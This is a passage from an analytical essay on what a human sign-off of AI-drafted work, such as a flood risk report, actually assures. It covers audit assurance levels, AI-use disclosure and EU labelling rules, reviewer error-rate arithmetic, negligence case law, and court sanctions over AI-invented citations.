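Time per item is useful when compared with how long a careful check takes. The research assistants who annotated the Los Angeles cases needed about 14 minutes for each, more than three times as long as the court's attorneys spend. Jarmak warns that a quick check isn't necessarily negligent, because an expert may know exactly where to look. It can therefore help to see how the times vary. An engineer who takes three minutes over a simple site and two hours over a complicated one is probably responding to what he reads, while one who takes three minutes over every report probably isn't.

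Missed planted errors are the most direct evidence that a reviewer signs without checking. A lender could arrange for the engineer's firm to add ten altered reports to his queue, for instance with ground floors half a metre below the flood level given in the appendix. If he signs all ten, his signature on the others gives the lender very little reason to rely on them. Catching all ten would be less conclusive, because tests with planted errors can overstate how many real errors a reviewer catches, as *Counting the Bandages* notes.

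The lender can also ask whether a review has ever changed a result. Edits to the wording do not count for much, since an engineer can improve a sentence without checking the number in it. A refusal may not count either if it had no effect. Jarmak describes reviews that record a rejection but leave the system free to continue the work. Better evidence would be a draft that gave the risk as 1 in 200, a note that the drain under the road was blocked, and a signed report with a different figure. If a firm has signed thousands of AI reports and cannot find one such case, either its AI system is remarkably good or the firm is not really checking the reports.

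## What a sign-off covers and how far others may rely on it

Even a careful engineer will check only some parts of a flood report. The buyer sees one signature on the last page and may assume it covers the whole report. The engineer can prevent this by stating which claims he endorses in which version of the report, what he checked, and who may rely on his endorsement and until when.

He might write: "I recalculated the yearly risk of river flooding for the ground floors on plan C, using gauge records from 1974 to 2025, and inspected the drain under the road. I did not assess rainwater from the hill. Buyers of the forty houses and their lenders may rely on this finding until the floor levels, the drain or the flood defences change." A buyer who plans to sleep in the basement then knows to ask someone about rainwater from the hill. The list of changes helps her more than an expiry date would,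 because the developer could alter the plans next week.

An endorser can also exclude so much that the sign-off covers little. If the engineer adds that he did not check the ground survey, he endorses only the claim that the risk is 1 in 200 provided the survey is right. This may be all he can honestly offer, but the buyer needs to rely on the 1 in 200 figure itself, so someone else has to endorse the survey.

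### Positive and negative assurance

Auditors have long given sign-offs of different strengths. An auditor who gives positive assurance states her opinion that a company's accounts are fair. If she gives negative assurance, she reports only that nothing has come to her attention to suggest they are wrong. By "assurance" auditors mean confidence based on evidence, not the personal guarantee that Moran and Hinchman discuss.

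The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) calls these two levels reasonable and limited assurance. Its standard for information other than past financial accounts, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, defines them by how much risk of a wrong conclusion remains. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must reduce that risk to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, she may do less work and accept more risk, and she words her conclusion to reflect this.

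An engineer giving positive assurance would write that in his opinion the yearly risk is about 1 in 200. To give negative assurance, he would write that he found no reason to think the figure materially wrong. Someone who never looked could truthfully write the same thing. The IAASB therefore requires enough work to raise users' confidence by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount, and the auditor's report must describe the basis for the conclusion. The definitions give no percentages, so a reader still has to look at what the auditor did.

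A signature alone on an AI draft does not show which level of assurance the engineer intends. A buyer is likely to read it as positive assurance, but an engineer who read through the draft and noticed nothing odd has grounds only for negative assurance.

Auditors also do some work without giving a conclusion, such as carrying out checks agreed with the client and reporting the results. The IAASB does not count this as assurance. This kind of report suits an endorser who has run a single tool, like the lawyer whose program confirmed that every case in a brief exists. She can report that result and let readers draw their own conclusions.

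Several of the IAASB's other rules would also improve sign-offs on AI outputs:

- The people who will use the conclusion must be able to see the criteria behind it. A buyer needs to know whether "materially wrong" means off by a tenth or by a factor of four.
- Misstatements include omissions, so an auditor cannot ignore a blocked drain because the draft never mentions it.
- An auditor who cannot get enough evidence, and for whom a qualified conclusion would not be enough, must decline to give a conclusion or withdraw if the law allows it.
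- If a client limits the work so severely that she expects to reach no conclusion, she must normally refuse the job as an assurance engagement.

A sign-off on an AI draft can give a buyer less independent scrutiny than an audit gives a shareholder. An auditor usually examines a statement that somebody else, such as the company's management, has already made and must answer for. An engineer who signs an AI draft may be the only person who answers for it as well as the one who checks it. The buyer would get something closer to an audit if one engineer adopted the draft as his own and another reviewed it.

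### When an edit makes a check out of date

A sign-off covers the version that the endorser saw. In Alglave and Cousot's passport example, the applicant edits a draft after an AI agent has successfully checked it. The edit makes the check out of date, but the record of the check stays unchanged in the agent's context. The agent needs a new check and the authority to act on the edited draft, since an applicant who agreed to submit the earlier version did not necessarily agree to submit this one.

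Alglave and Cousot's framework records the person or system that acted at each step, along with the object, the evidence, the authority and the time. An engineer's sign-off could include much the same details. If it names plan C and the buyer's contract names plan D, the buyer can see the mismatch without knowing any hydrology. A hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, would also let her confirm that she has the file the engineer signed.

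Neither precaution helps if the builder quietly departs from the plans. Under Alglave and Cousot's strict rule for unobserved changes, a safeguard may approve a step only if every situation that fits its observations would pass the checks. A buyer holding a genuine report on plan C cannot tell whether the builder followed that plan or set the floors half a metre lower, so under this rule she should not rely on the report until someone measures the floors. People could hardly buy houses if they applied the rule to every possible change, but it helps identify which observations are worth making, such as measuring the floors, which is cheap.

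Some edits obviously do not matter, such as correcting the spelling of the street name. The engineer can compare the two versions and recheck only the claims that depend on what changed. The developer should not decide whether an edit is minor, because he may not know that a floor level on page 3 affects a probability on page 20.

### What disclosing AI use leaves out

Many institutions ask people to disclose that they used AI. A disclosure describes how a document was produced, but not what anyone checked in it. Two engineers could both truthfully write "AI drafted section 3" even if one recalculated every figure in the section and the other never opened it. Mirończuk makes this point about scholarship. When an author writes that she used a model to suggest citations, readers still do not know whether she read the papers.

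Academic journals have tried disclosure on a large scale. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. About 70 percent had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these required authors to disclose its use. Only 27 journals banned AI use. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

Few authors seem to have complied. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1 percent, disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated proportion of AI content was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which He and Bu interpret as 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. On that reading, about 17 percent of all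 papers used AI, and the share was almost as high among papers without a disclosure.

These numbers are rough. He and Bu's method estimates AI use across groups of papers, not in particular ones, and it cannot distinguish polished grammar from generated text. They looked for disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed any made only in a cover letter, where a few journals ask for them. Some policies may also have been too new to have much effect. Still, the use of AI grew at about the same rate in journals with and without policies. About 70 percent of journals had a policy, and two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in those journals, which is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference.

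Disclosure would be less burdensome if it were required only for uses that matter. Mirończuk describes a proposal by Resnik and Hosseini under which authors must disclose AI use that is intentional and substantial, for example because it produces evidence or analysis that affects a study's conclusions. Disclosure of editing help would be optional. Readers would get fewer and more relevant disclosures, but would still need a separate statement of what the author checked.

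### Labels under the EU AI Act

Journals typically ask authors both to disclose AI use and to take responsibility for the result. The EU's AI Act lets publishers of text do one or the other. Article 50(4) requires organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The labelling duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

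The full guidelines, which the European Commission (2026) describes as a first interpretation, set a fairly high standard for review. Someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance of the text and at least check its facts. A spelling check, a review by another AI system, or an editor's cursory approval does not count. The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to change the substance after the editor has signed off. This is the passport problem again, but the rule covers only later changes by AI, so a human editor could presumably introduce an error after the review without losing the exception.

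The person or body with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication. The Commission wants publishers to make it easy to find out who this is and how to contact them, but it accepts having this information in a website's terms and conditions.

The flood report itself probably falls outside Article 50(4). The Commission does not count text as published if only a small, closed group can read it, and it gives a consultant's advice to a client as an example of text outside the rule. If the local council posted an AI-written summary of the report on its website, it would have to label the summary unless somebody had properly reviewed it.

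A reader can infer little from a missing label. A journalist may have written the article without AI, or an AI may have written it and an editor checked it. The publisher may also have broken the law, or published the article before August 2026. Even when the exception applies, the publisher need not tell readers that a review took place or what the reviewer checked. The exception covers only text, so a publisher who posts realistic AI footage of the actual site staying dry in a storm must label it even if an editor reviewed it carefully.

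Watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect, are evidence that a machine handled a text, but they do not show how much a person checked it. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, observes that the watermark on text from Anthropic's Claude also flags writing that the model only proofread, while a publisher can release an entirely AI-written article without a label. AI companies have a separate duty under the EU AI Act to mark their systems' outputs, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026.

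Organisations that break the rules in Article 50 risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. They can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code, which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, an article in the media law newsletter IRIS, reports that signatories commit to having policies for human review before publication.

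### How readers respond to labels

Readers seem to think less of work when they learn an AI did part of it. Mirończuk reports a 2023 experiment in which Niszczota and Conway asked 402 people in the United States about a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. Participants found delegating to the model less morally acceptable, expected less accurate work from it, and trusted the researcher less to oversee future projects. None of them learned whether the researcher had checked the output. Their low expectations might have been reasonable given what they knew, but the experiment does not show that the work would have been worse. He and Bu suggest that fear of this sort of reaction is one reason authors don't disclose their use of AI.

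Readers may not check an answer even when a publisher makes it easy. Jülich cites an experiment by Knor and colleagues on political search queries, in which cues such as cited sources did not make participants significantly more likely to verify an answer. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and people may check more carefully when the question is about a house rather than politics. But an endorser who doesn't check the answer should not count on readers to follow the links.

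Neither experiment tested a "reviewed by a person" label. Such a label might restore the trust readers lose when AI use is disclosed, but it might also make them even less inclined to check for errors. Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same report, with several errors in it, under different labels. One group would be told only that AI wrote it, another that an engineer reviewed it, and a third exactly what the engineer checked. The best label would raise readers' trust in the parts the engineer checked and leave them cautious about the rest.

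### How much a signature should reassure the buyer

How far the buyer should trust a signed report depends on how often the AI is wrong and on what the engineer does with its drafts. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong. The engineer rejects a share d of the wrong drafts and a share f of the right ones. The chance that a signed report is wrong is then

e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

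The error rate among signed drafts is the share of all drafts that are wrong and get signed, divided by the share that get signed at all. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and the engineer rejects 60 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones. He signs 40 wrong drafts and 855 right ones, so 4.5 percent of the signed drafts are wrong.

| Drafts that are wrong (e) | Wrong drafts rejected (d) | Right drafts rejected (f) | Signed reports that are wrong |
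|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 30% | 1% | 0.7% |

An engineer who gives positive assurance is in effect claiming a higher d than one who gives negative assurance, and the first two rows show how much this can matter. The third row is a rubber stamp, which leaves the error rate at 10 percent. Rejecting a third of the drafts at random would also leave it there, because it would discard right and wrong drafts in equal proportion. If an engineer judged drafts as the programmers in the previous section judged assertions, with d at 49 percent and f at 26 percent, about 7 percent of the signed reports would be wrong.

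In the last row the AI is much better and the engineer much worse, perhaps because errors are so rare that he has stopped expecting them. His review removes less than a third of the risk, but the signed reports are still safer than in any other row. Even this system's unsigned drafts, at 1 percent, are slightly safer than the weaker system's reports after a very good engineer has signed them. A buyer therefore needs to ask about the AI as well as the engineer.

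A second reviewer helps if he makes his mistakes independently of the first. If he is as good as the first, catching 60 percent of errors (d) and rejecting 5 percent of correct reports (f), the share of approved reports that are wrong falls from 4.5 percent to 1.9 percent. If he always agrees with the first, it stays at 4.5 percent. Most real pairs are somewhere in between. For example, if the second reviewer catches only 20 percent of the errors the first missed, because both learned from the same textbook, 3.8 percent of the reports they both sign are wrong.

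Two reviewers can do worse than one if each relies on the other. If both relax and catch only 30 percent of the errors, 5.7 percent of the reports they both sign will be wrong, compared with 4.5 percent for one careful engineer.

Whether a remaining risk of 4.5 percent is acceptable depends on what the buyer stands to lose. Suppose a wrong report would cost her $40,000 on average, and an independent engineer would charge $600 to check it. If he would catch 60 percent of the remaining errors, the check would save her about $1,070 on average. It is therefore worth buying unless she would lose a lot by walking away from a sound house. If the remaining risk were 0.7 percent, the same check would save her only about $170.

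Few buyers know e, d or f, and an average may not apply to their site. At sites with blocked drains, e might be 40 percent rather than 10 percent, and the same engineer's signature would leave a risk of about 22 percent. A lender who orders hundreds of reports can better estimate these numbers, for instance by planting errors among the drafts or having a sample rechecked.

### What a clean sample shows

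Suppose the lender picks 60 signed reports at random, has a second engineer redo them thoroughly, and finds no errors. The lender can then be 95 percent confident that no more than 4.9 percent of the signed reports are wrong. If the true rate were 4.9 percent, a sample of 60 would have no errors only about one time in twenty, because 0.951⁶⁰ is about 0.05, and at any higher rate this would happen less often.

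This is good evidence against a rubber stamp. If the engineer had signed everything and 10 percent of the drafts were wrong, a clean sample of 60 would turn up about once in 550 samples. But a firm with a 4.5 percent error rate would produce a clean sample about 6 percent of the time, so the result does not show that the reports are nearly perfect. To get the upper bound on the error rate below 1 percent, the lender would need about 300 clean reports.

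The calculation assumes that the second engineer catches every error. If he catches only 60 percent, the upper bound rises from 4.9 to about 8 percent. The calculation also assumes a random sample. If the firm chose the 60 reports itself, the lender would learn mostly about the firm's ability to pick good reports.

### What defeats reliance

Some defeaters undermine only the signature. If the buyer learns that the engineer signed sixty reports in an afternoon, she should again estimate the risk at roughly 10 percent, as she would for an unsigned draft. If the AI system has a very good record, she may still be justified in relying on the draft for small decisions.

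Evidence against the finding itself can have a much larger effect. Suppose a neighbour shows her photographs of deep water in the street, and such photographs are ten times as likely to exist if the report is wrong as if it is right. Her estimate of the chance that the report is wrong should rise from 4.5 percent to about 32 percent, even though the engineer did his job properly.

She should also ask whether other engineers refused to sign. A developer who wants a favourable report can take the same draft to one engineer after another until someone signs it. If he will try up to three, each as good as the engineer in the table's first row and judging independently, a wrong draft has a 78 percent chance of being signed. About 8 percent of signed reports would then be wrong, instead of 4.5 percent. If the buyer learns that two engineers refused a draft before a third signed it, the chance that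 it is wrong is about 87 percent, even if the third engineer was honest and careful. Firms could make it harder to shop for a signature by keeping refusals in a register that lenders can search.

Other defeaters concern scope. The buyer may discover that the engineer signed an earlier plan, wrote the report for the developer's insurance and not for buyers, or has withdrawn it. In each case, the finding may be correct but not cover what she needs to know. A new fault in the AI system is harder to assess. If its makers announce that it misreads tidal gauges, a buyer beside an inland river can probably still rely on the report, but she may need to ask the engineer which kind of gauge he used.

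A buyer can rely on a report without investigating every possible reason to doubt it. But she should not ignore a reason she already has, and she should look harder for others when the decision is expensive or hard to reverse.

### Chains of endorsers

People often rely on an endorsement that relies on earlier ones. A data company certifies a rainfall table, an engineer uses the table in a flood report, a surveyor cites the report in a valuation, and a lender who may never see the table approves a mortgage based on the valuation.

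Small risks add up along such a chain. If a finding depends on five inputs, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one is wrong. The engineer's own checking does little to reduce that risk if he takes the inputs on trust.

A chain can also look stronger than it is when several signatures depend on one check. Three independent reviewers, each with d at 60 percent and f at 5 percent, would reduce a 10 percent error rate to 0.8 percent. If the surveyor and the lender's manager approved the report only because the engineer had signed it, the rate would still be 4.5 percent. The lender should therefore count the independent checks rather than the signatures. Endorsers could make this easier by stating separately what they checked themselves and what they accepted from someone else.

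The claim may also change as it is passed on. The engineer's "1 in 200 a year from the river, for plan C" might become "low flood risk" in the valuation and "no known flood problem" in the estate agent's brochure. Alglave and Cousot treat a summary that changes a message's claim as a new message that needs its own check. By this standard, the engineer has not endorsed the brochure, and whoever wrote it cannot defend it by pointing to his seal. AI systems that summarise documents for other AI systems could make many such changes before anyone reads the result.

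Nobody in the chain can pass on more assurance than they received unless they do some work of their own. If the engineer gave only negative assurance, the surveyor can give a positive opinion only by examining the calculation herself or asking someone competent to examine it, not by repeating the engineer's assurance with more confidence.

Auditors often have to rely on specialists in other fields, such as a hydrologist who assesses a company's flood losses. The IAASB (2026) has amended its standards to fit new ethics rules on using an external expert's work. The changes apply to audits and reviews of financial statements for periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, and to assurance engagements that begin on or after that date. Mortgage lenders have no comparable standard for relying on a valuation that cites an engineer who signed an AI draft.

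A reason to doubt a claim may surface at one end of the chain and never reach the other. If the data company corrects its rainfall table, it can tell the engineer who bought the table, and he can tell the developer. But he may not know that a surveyor has cited his report, and the lender may approve more mortgages before it hears of the correction. Anyone who relies on another person's endorsement should therefore tell that person, or at least record where the claim came from, so that a correction can pass along the same chain.

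## Liability and correction when an endorsed output is wrong

Suppose the buyer's kitchen floods in her second winter. An investigator finds that the true yearly risk was 1 in 50, because the drain under the road was blocked. The developer hired and paid the engineer, so the buyer never had a contract with him. Whether he owes her anything depends on law that judges developed for accountants, bankers and surveyors long before AI.

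### When someone outside the contract can recover

In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), a firm of accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing the importer would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender the accountants had not known about, lost its money and sued. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, of New York's highest court, rejected its negligence claim. He feared that allowing it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" for a careless slip. Nine years earlier, he had let a buyer of beans recover from a public weigher who overstated the beans' weight. The weigher knew this buyer would use his certificate to work out the price.

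Cardozo let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim against the accountants, because someone who certifies a fact as true to his own knowledge, when he has no such knowledge, can commit fraud even if he hopes the fact is true. An engineer who signs an AI's draft unread, but writes that he recalculated a figure in it, could face the same kind of claim.

English law took a broader view of negligence in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). A bank told an advertising agency that the agency's client was good for its ordinary business engagements. The agency relied on this and lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who gives information can owe a duty of care without a contract if they take responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relies on it. But the bank had given its reply "without responsibility", so the agency's claim failed.

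The House of Lords narrowed the duty in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that showed a profit when there had been a loss. The Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because company law requires audits to help shareholders jointly supervise the managers, not to help individuals decide what to buy. An adviser generally owes a duty only if they know who will receive the statement, at least as members of an identifiable group, what the recipients will use it for, and that the recipients are likely to rely on it without making their own enquiries.

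Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, similarly limits liability for careless false information. A professional who supplies it is liable to the limited group he means to guide, or knows his client means to guide, even if he doesn't know their names. Their loss must come from justifiably relying on the information in the kind of transaction he had in mind. Many US states follow this rule, but New York still requires a closer link between an accountant and the person who relied.

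### The flood buyer's claim

The tests in these authorities are much the same, and the buyer has a good case under them if the engineer knew that the developer would give the report to the buyers of the forty houses.

| Question | The flood buyer | Someone who would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the engineer know who would receive the report? | Yes, as one of forty buyers | A neighbour who happens to read a copy |
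| Did he know what they would use it for? | Yes, to decide whether to buy a house | An investor valuing the developer's shares |
| Was it reasonable to rely on it? | Yes, she knows no hydrology and had no warning | A buyer who ignored photographs of deep water in the street |
| Did he disclaim responsibility? | No | A commercial lender whom he told in writing not to rely on it |

The neighbour is in the same position as the eavesdropper in the debate about assurance. He cannot sue because the engineer took on no responsibility to him. The law therefore matches the assurance view on who may hold a speaker to account, but it does not settle who has reason to believe the speaker.

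A disclaimer will not always protect the engineer from liability. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender, which passed the report to the buyer. He noticed that the chimney breasts had been removed but did not check whether the chimney above was still supported, and it later fell through the roof. The House of Lords held that he owed the buyer a duty and that his disclaimer was unreasonable, since people buying modest houses commonly relied on such valuations. A court might well treat a flood report for house buyers the same way. It would probably be more willing to enforce a disclaimer against a bank that could afford its own engineer.

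The buyer must also prove that the engineer was careless. If he inspected the drain properly and it became blocked a month later, he owes her nothing, even though his signature led her to buy the house. She must then prove that his carelessness caused her loss. Suppose the error came from a fault in a river gauge that no careful engineer would have detected. An engineer who signed the report without reading it was careless, but he can argue that a careful one would have given her the same figure. He may therefore owe no damages, even though his signature was worthless as evidence.

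If she paid $400,000 for a house that was worth $360,000 given its true flood risk, the usual starting point for damages is the $40,000 difference. She cannot normally claim for a further fall in value caused by a local factory closing, because the engineer gave no advice about that.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with an AI

In the United States, jurors often decide whether a professional was careless. They may now also consider evidence that an AI was right and the professional overruled it.

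In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 adults to imagine they were jurors in a case against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain bleed case, about 73 percent sided with the patient when an AI had found the bleed, 50 percent when the AI had missed it too, and 56 percent when the radiologist had not used AI. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79, 64 and 65 percent. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist when they were told how often the AI made mistakes.

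The AI's error rate matters because a trial usually concerns only the disagreement that ended badly. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. The AI flags 45 of them, but it also flags 50 of the 950 healthy scans. More than half of its flags are false alarms, so a radiologist who overrules a flag will often be right, but jurors never see those cases. If radiologists expect blame whenever they overrule a correct flag, they have a reason to order a follow-up scan for every patient the AI flags, even when they think it is unnecessary.

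An earlier experiment suggests that people's judgments of a doctor also depend on whether the AI recommended standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 US adults to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. Participants judged a doctor more favourably if she accepted an AI's advice to give standard care than if she rejected it. But when the AI advised nonstandard care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

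In both experiments, people read short descriptions, without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating together. Real juries might be more forgiving of a doctor who recorded at the time why she disagreed. An engineer who changes the AI's figure from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 should write down his reason when he makes the change, partly because people are unlikely to believe a reason he first gives after a flood.

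### What lawyers certify by signing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs, files or later argues from a document in a US federal court certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and its factual claims have evidence behind them or are likely to get it. She also certifies that she has no improper purpose, such as delay. She does not guarantee that her claims are true, but she does certify that she made a reasonable inquiry, which an engineer's seal alone does not establish.

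In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), one lawyer used ChatGPT for research and another signed the resulting brief, which cited six cases that did not exist. When the court asked for copies, the lawyers filed opinions that ChatGPT had also invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using AI for help, but he fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, partly because they kept defending the cases after others questioned whether they existed. He also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

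Courts also punish people who only lend their names to a document. In *Wadsworth v Walmart* (2025), a lawyer used his firm's AI tool to add authorities to a motion, and eight of the nine cases the motion cited did not exist. The judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. Two colleagues whose signatures were on the motion had not read it, and the judge fined them $1,000 each.

In *Lacey v State Farm* (2025), AI errors passed through a chain of endorsers. A lawyer used AI to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who put it into a brief without knowing where the citations came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him, until he looked for the cases. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers removed both and filed a new version that still contained other AI errors.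 He ordered the firms to pay $31,100.

In England's leading case, a homeless man's claim against a London council cited five legal authorities that did not exist. His solicitors called these "minor citation errors" and "cosmetic errors", according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). Legal Futures' *Judge condemns lawyers who produced “fake citations” to court* reports that Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay £2,000 each, and cut the fees they could recover by £7,000 in total. He also had his ruling sent to their regulators.

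The matter then went to the more senior Divisional Court under the court's inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe it. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the judges considered it together with a case in which a solicitor had relied on his own client's legal research, although lawyers usually vouch for the law to their clients. Eighteen of the 45 authorities in that case did not exist. The judges decided against contempt proceedings for either lawyer. New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that they instead focused on heads of barristers' chambers and partners in law firms, who must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure that everyone understands their duties when using AI. Courts in future cases will ask whether they did.

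Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions on AI-invented material in filings. By the spring of 2026 it held more than 1,000 decisions from around the world, many involving people without lawyers. The number of affected filings must be higher, because the database covers only filings that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. Sanctions range from a public warning to fines, costs orders, removal from the case and referral to a regulator. In the worst cases, English judges can start contempt proceedings or refer a lawyer to the police.

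### "The AI did it" in court

Courts have not accepted "the AI did it" as a defence. It is usually a poor excuse, because the lawyer had a duty to check that the cited cases existed, whoever or whatever produced them. In *Ayinde*, Mr Justice Ritchie could not determine whether AI had produced the fake cases, and this made no difference to his order.

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded the passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but the tribunal reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website,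 much as the proxy view of machine speech implies.

One lawyer who filed invented cases escaped punishment because the judge found no bad faith, not because the lawyer blamed AI. His client Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, had used Google's chatbot Bard for research, thinking it was a kind of search engine, and sent him three invented cases. The lawyer put them in a motion without checking because he believed they came from another lawyer whose work he trusted. Judge Jesse Furman called this embarrassing and certainly negligent. But a judge in that court who raises sanctions on his own initiative generally has to find bad faith.

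Judges tend to be more lenient with lawyers who immediately admit and correct an AI error, and harsher with those who call it cosmetic. Prompt disclosure can therefore reduce a penalty, but it does not excuse the original failure.

### Whether machine evidence needs a human expert

If the flood buyer sues, the developer might offer the court a new AI analysis that again puts the risk at 1 in 200. Under the law of evidence, the court would then have to decide whether a person must vouch for the machine's output before anyone may rely on it, which is the question behind the testimony gap.

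*Machine Testimony* (Andrea Roth, 2017) begins with a man whom US officers arrested near the Mexican border in 2003. He said he had been in Mexico. An officer had entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which put a digital tack on the map just north of the border. An appeal court accepted that the tack would have been classic hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as true, if a person had placed it by hand, but held that the hearsay rule did not apply because a machine had placed it.

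Roth thinks this misses a real question about credibility. A machine's design can make it produce falsehoods, its output can be ambiguous, and it can analyse an event wrongly, even though it does not lie or forget. She calls these "black box dangers". In her view, the programmer is not the sole source of the machine's claim, just as a human expert's teachers are not the sole source of her opinion. Requiring a person to testify therefore makes sense only if it helps jurors judge these dangers. Such testimony is sometimes unnecessary, and it can also be insufficient, because an expert who merely repeats the machine's output may add only a "veneer of scrutiny".

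She would rather let the other side test the machine before trial by running it with different inputs, much as a lawyer puts hypothetical questions to an expert, and in some cases by inspecting its source code. Roth (2023), in *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, argues that courts rely too heavily on cross-examination, which is good at exposing insincerity but cannot expose many other errors. Testing the machine is a sensible proposal for the flood case, because the buyer's lawyers would learn more from entering a blocked drain as an input and seeing whether the figure changed than from questioning an engineer who had never looked inside the system.

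In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires expert testimony to be reliable, including when the expert uses AI. It does not clearly cover AI output presented by a witness who, in the drafting committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button". Federal judges have been drafting Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to that output. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains how the committee revised the proposal in May 2026 after public comment. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

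Some commenters wanted an expert every time, while others thought unbiased tests should be enough. The draft favors having an expert but does not always require one. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the committee expects judges to exclude the evidence in most cases. But a party may overcome this by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show from validation studies that it seldom errs. This is close to the computational reliabilists' position. The committee also worried that a jury could hear the output with no expert to cross-examine, and suggested warning jurors not to assume the output is reliable just because a machine produced it.

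Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee's parent body declined to advance it in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The drafters then scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Some critics fear that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Until there is a rule, a party opposing AI evidence has to persuade each judge to ask how reliable the machine is.

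### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The department wanted independent assurance that the system worked as intended. It agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code.

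The errors came from a different use of AI. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said that just before issuing the report, its staff had used ChatGPT and the firm's own AI platform to shorten a summary of a court case and "complete and format" the citations. Staff reviewed the output and fixed some errors but missed others.

Formatting citations looks like what Mirończuk calls routine delegation, since it should not affect the substance. Asking a language model to complete a citation is different, because the model can fill a gap with a plausible title. The missing check was a simple comparison of every reference with the actual publication after the AI had finished. Deloitte had already trained its staff to review outputs against source materials, so what it lacked was a reliable way to make sure they did.

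A welfare academic noticed citation errors in the report, and a journalist took up the story. On 22 August 2025, seven weeks after the date on the report, Tania Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, forwarded the journalist's questions to Deloitte and asked for an answer by the end of the day. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written. It also gave a false title for an article by Terry Carney and cited the article to justify a recommendation about the system's architecture, although the journalist said the article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

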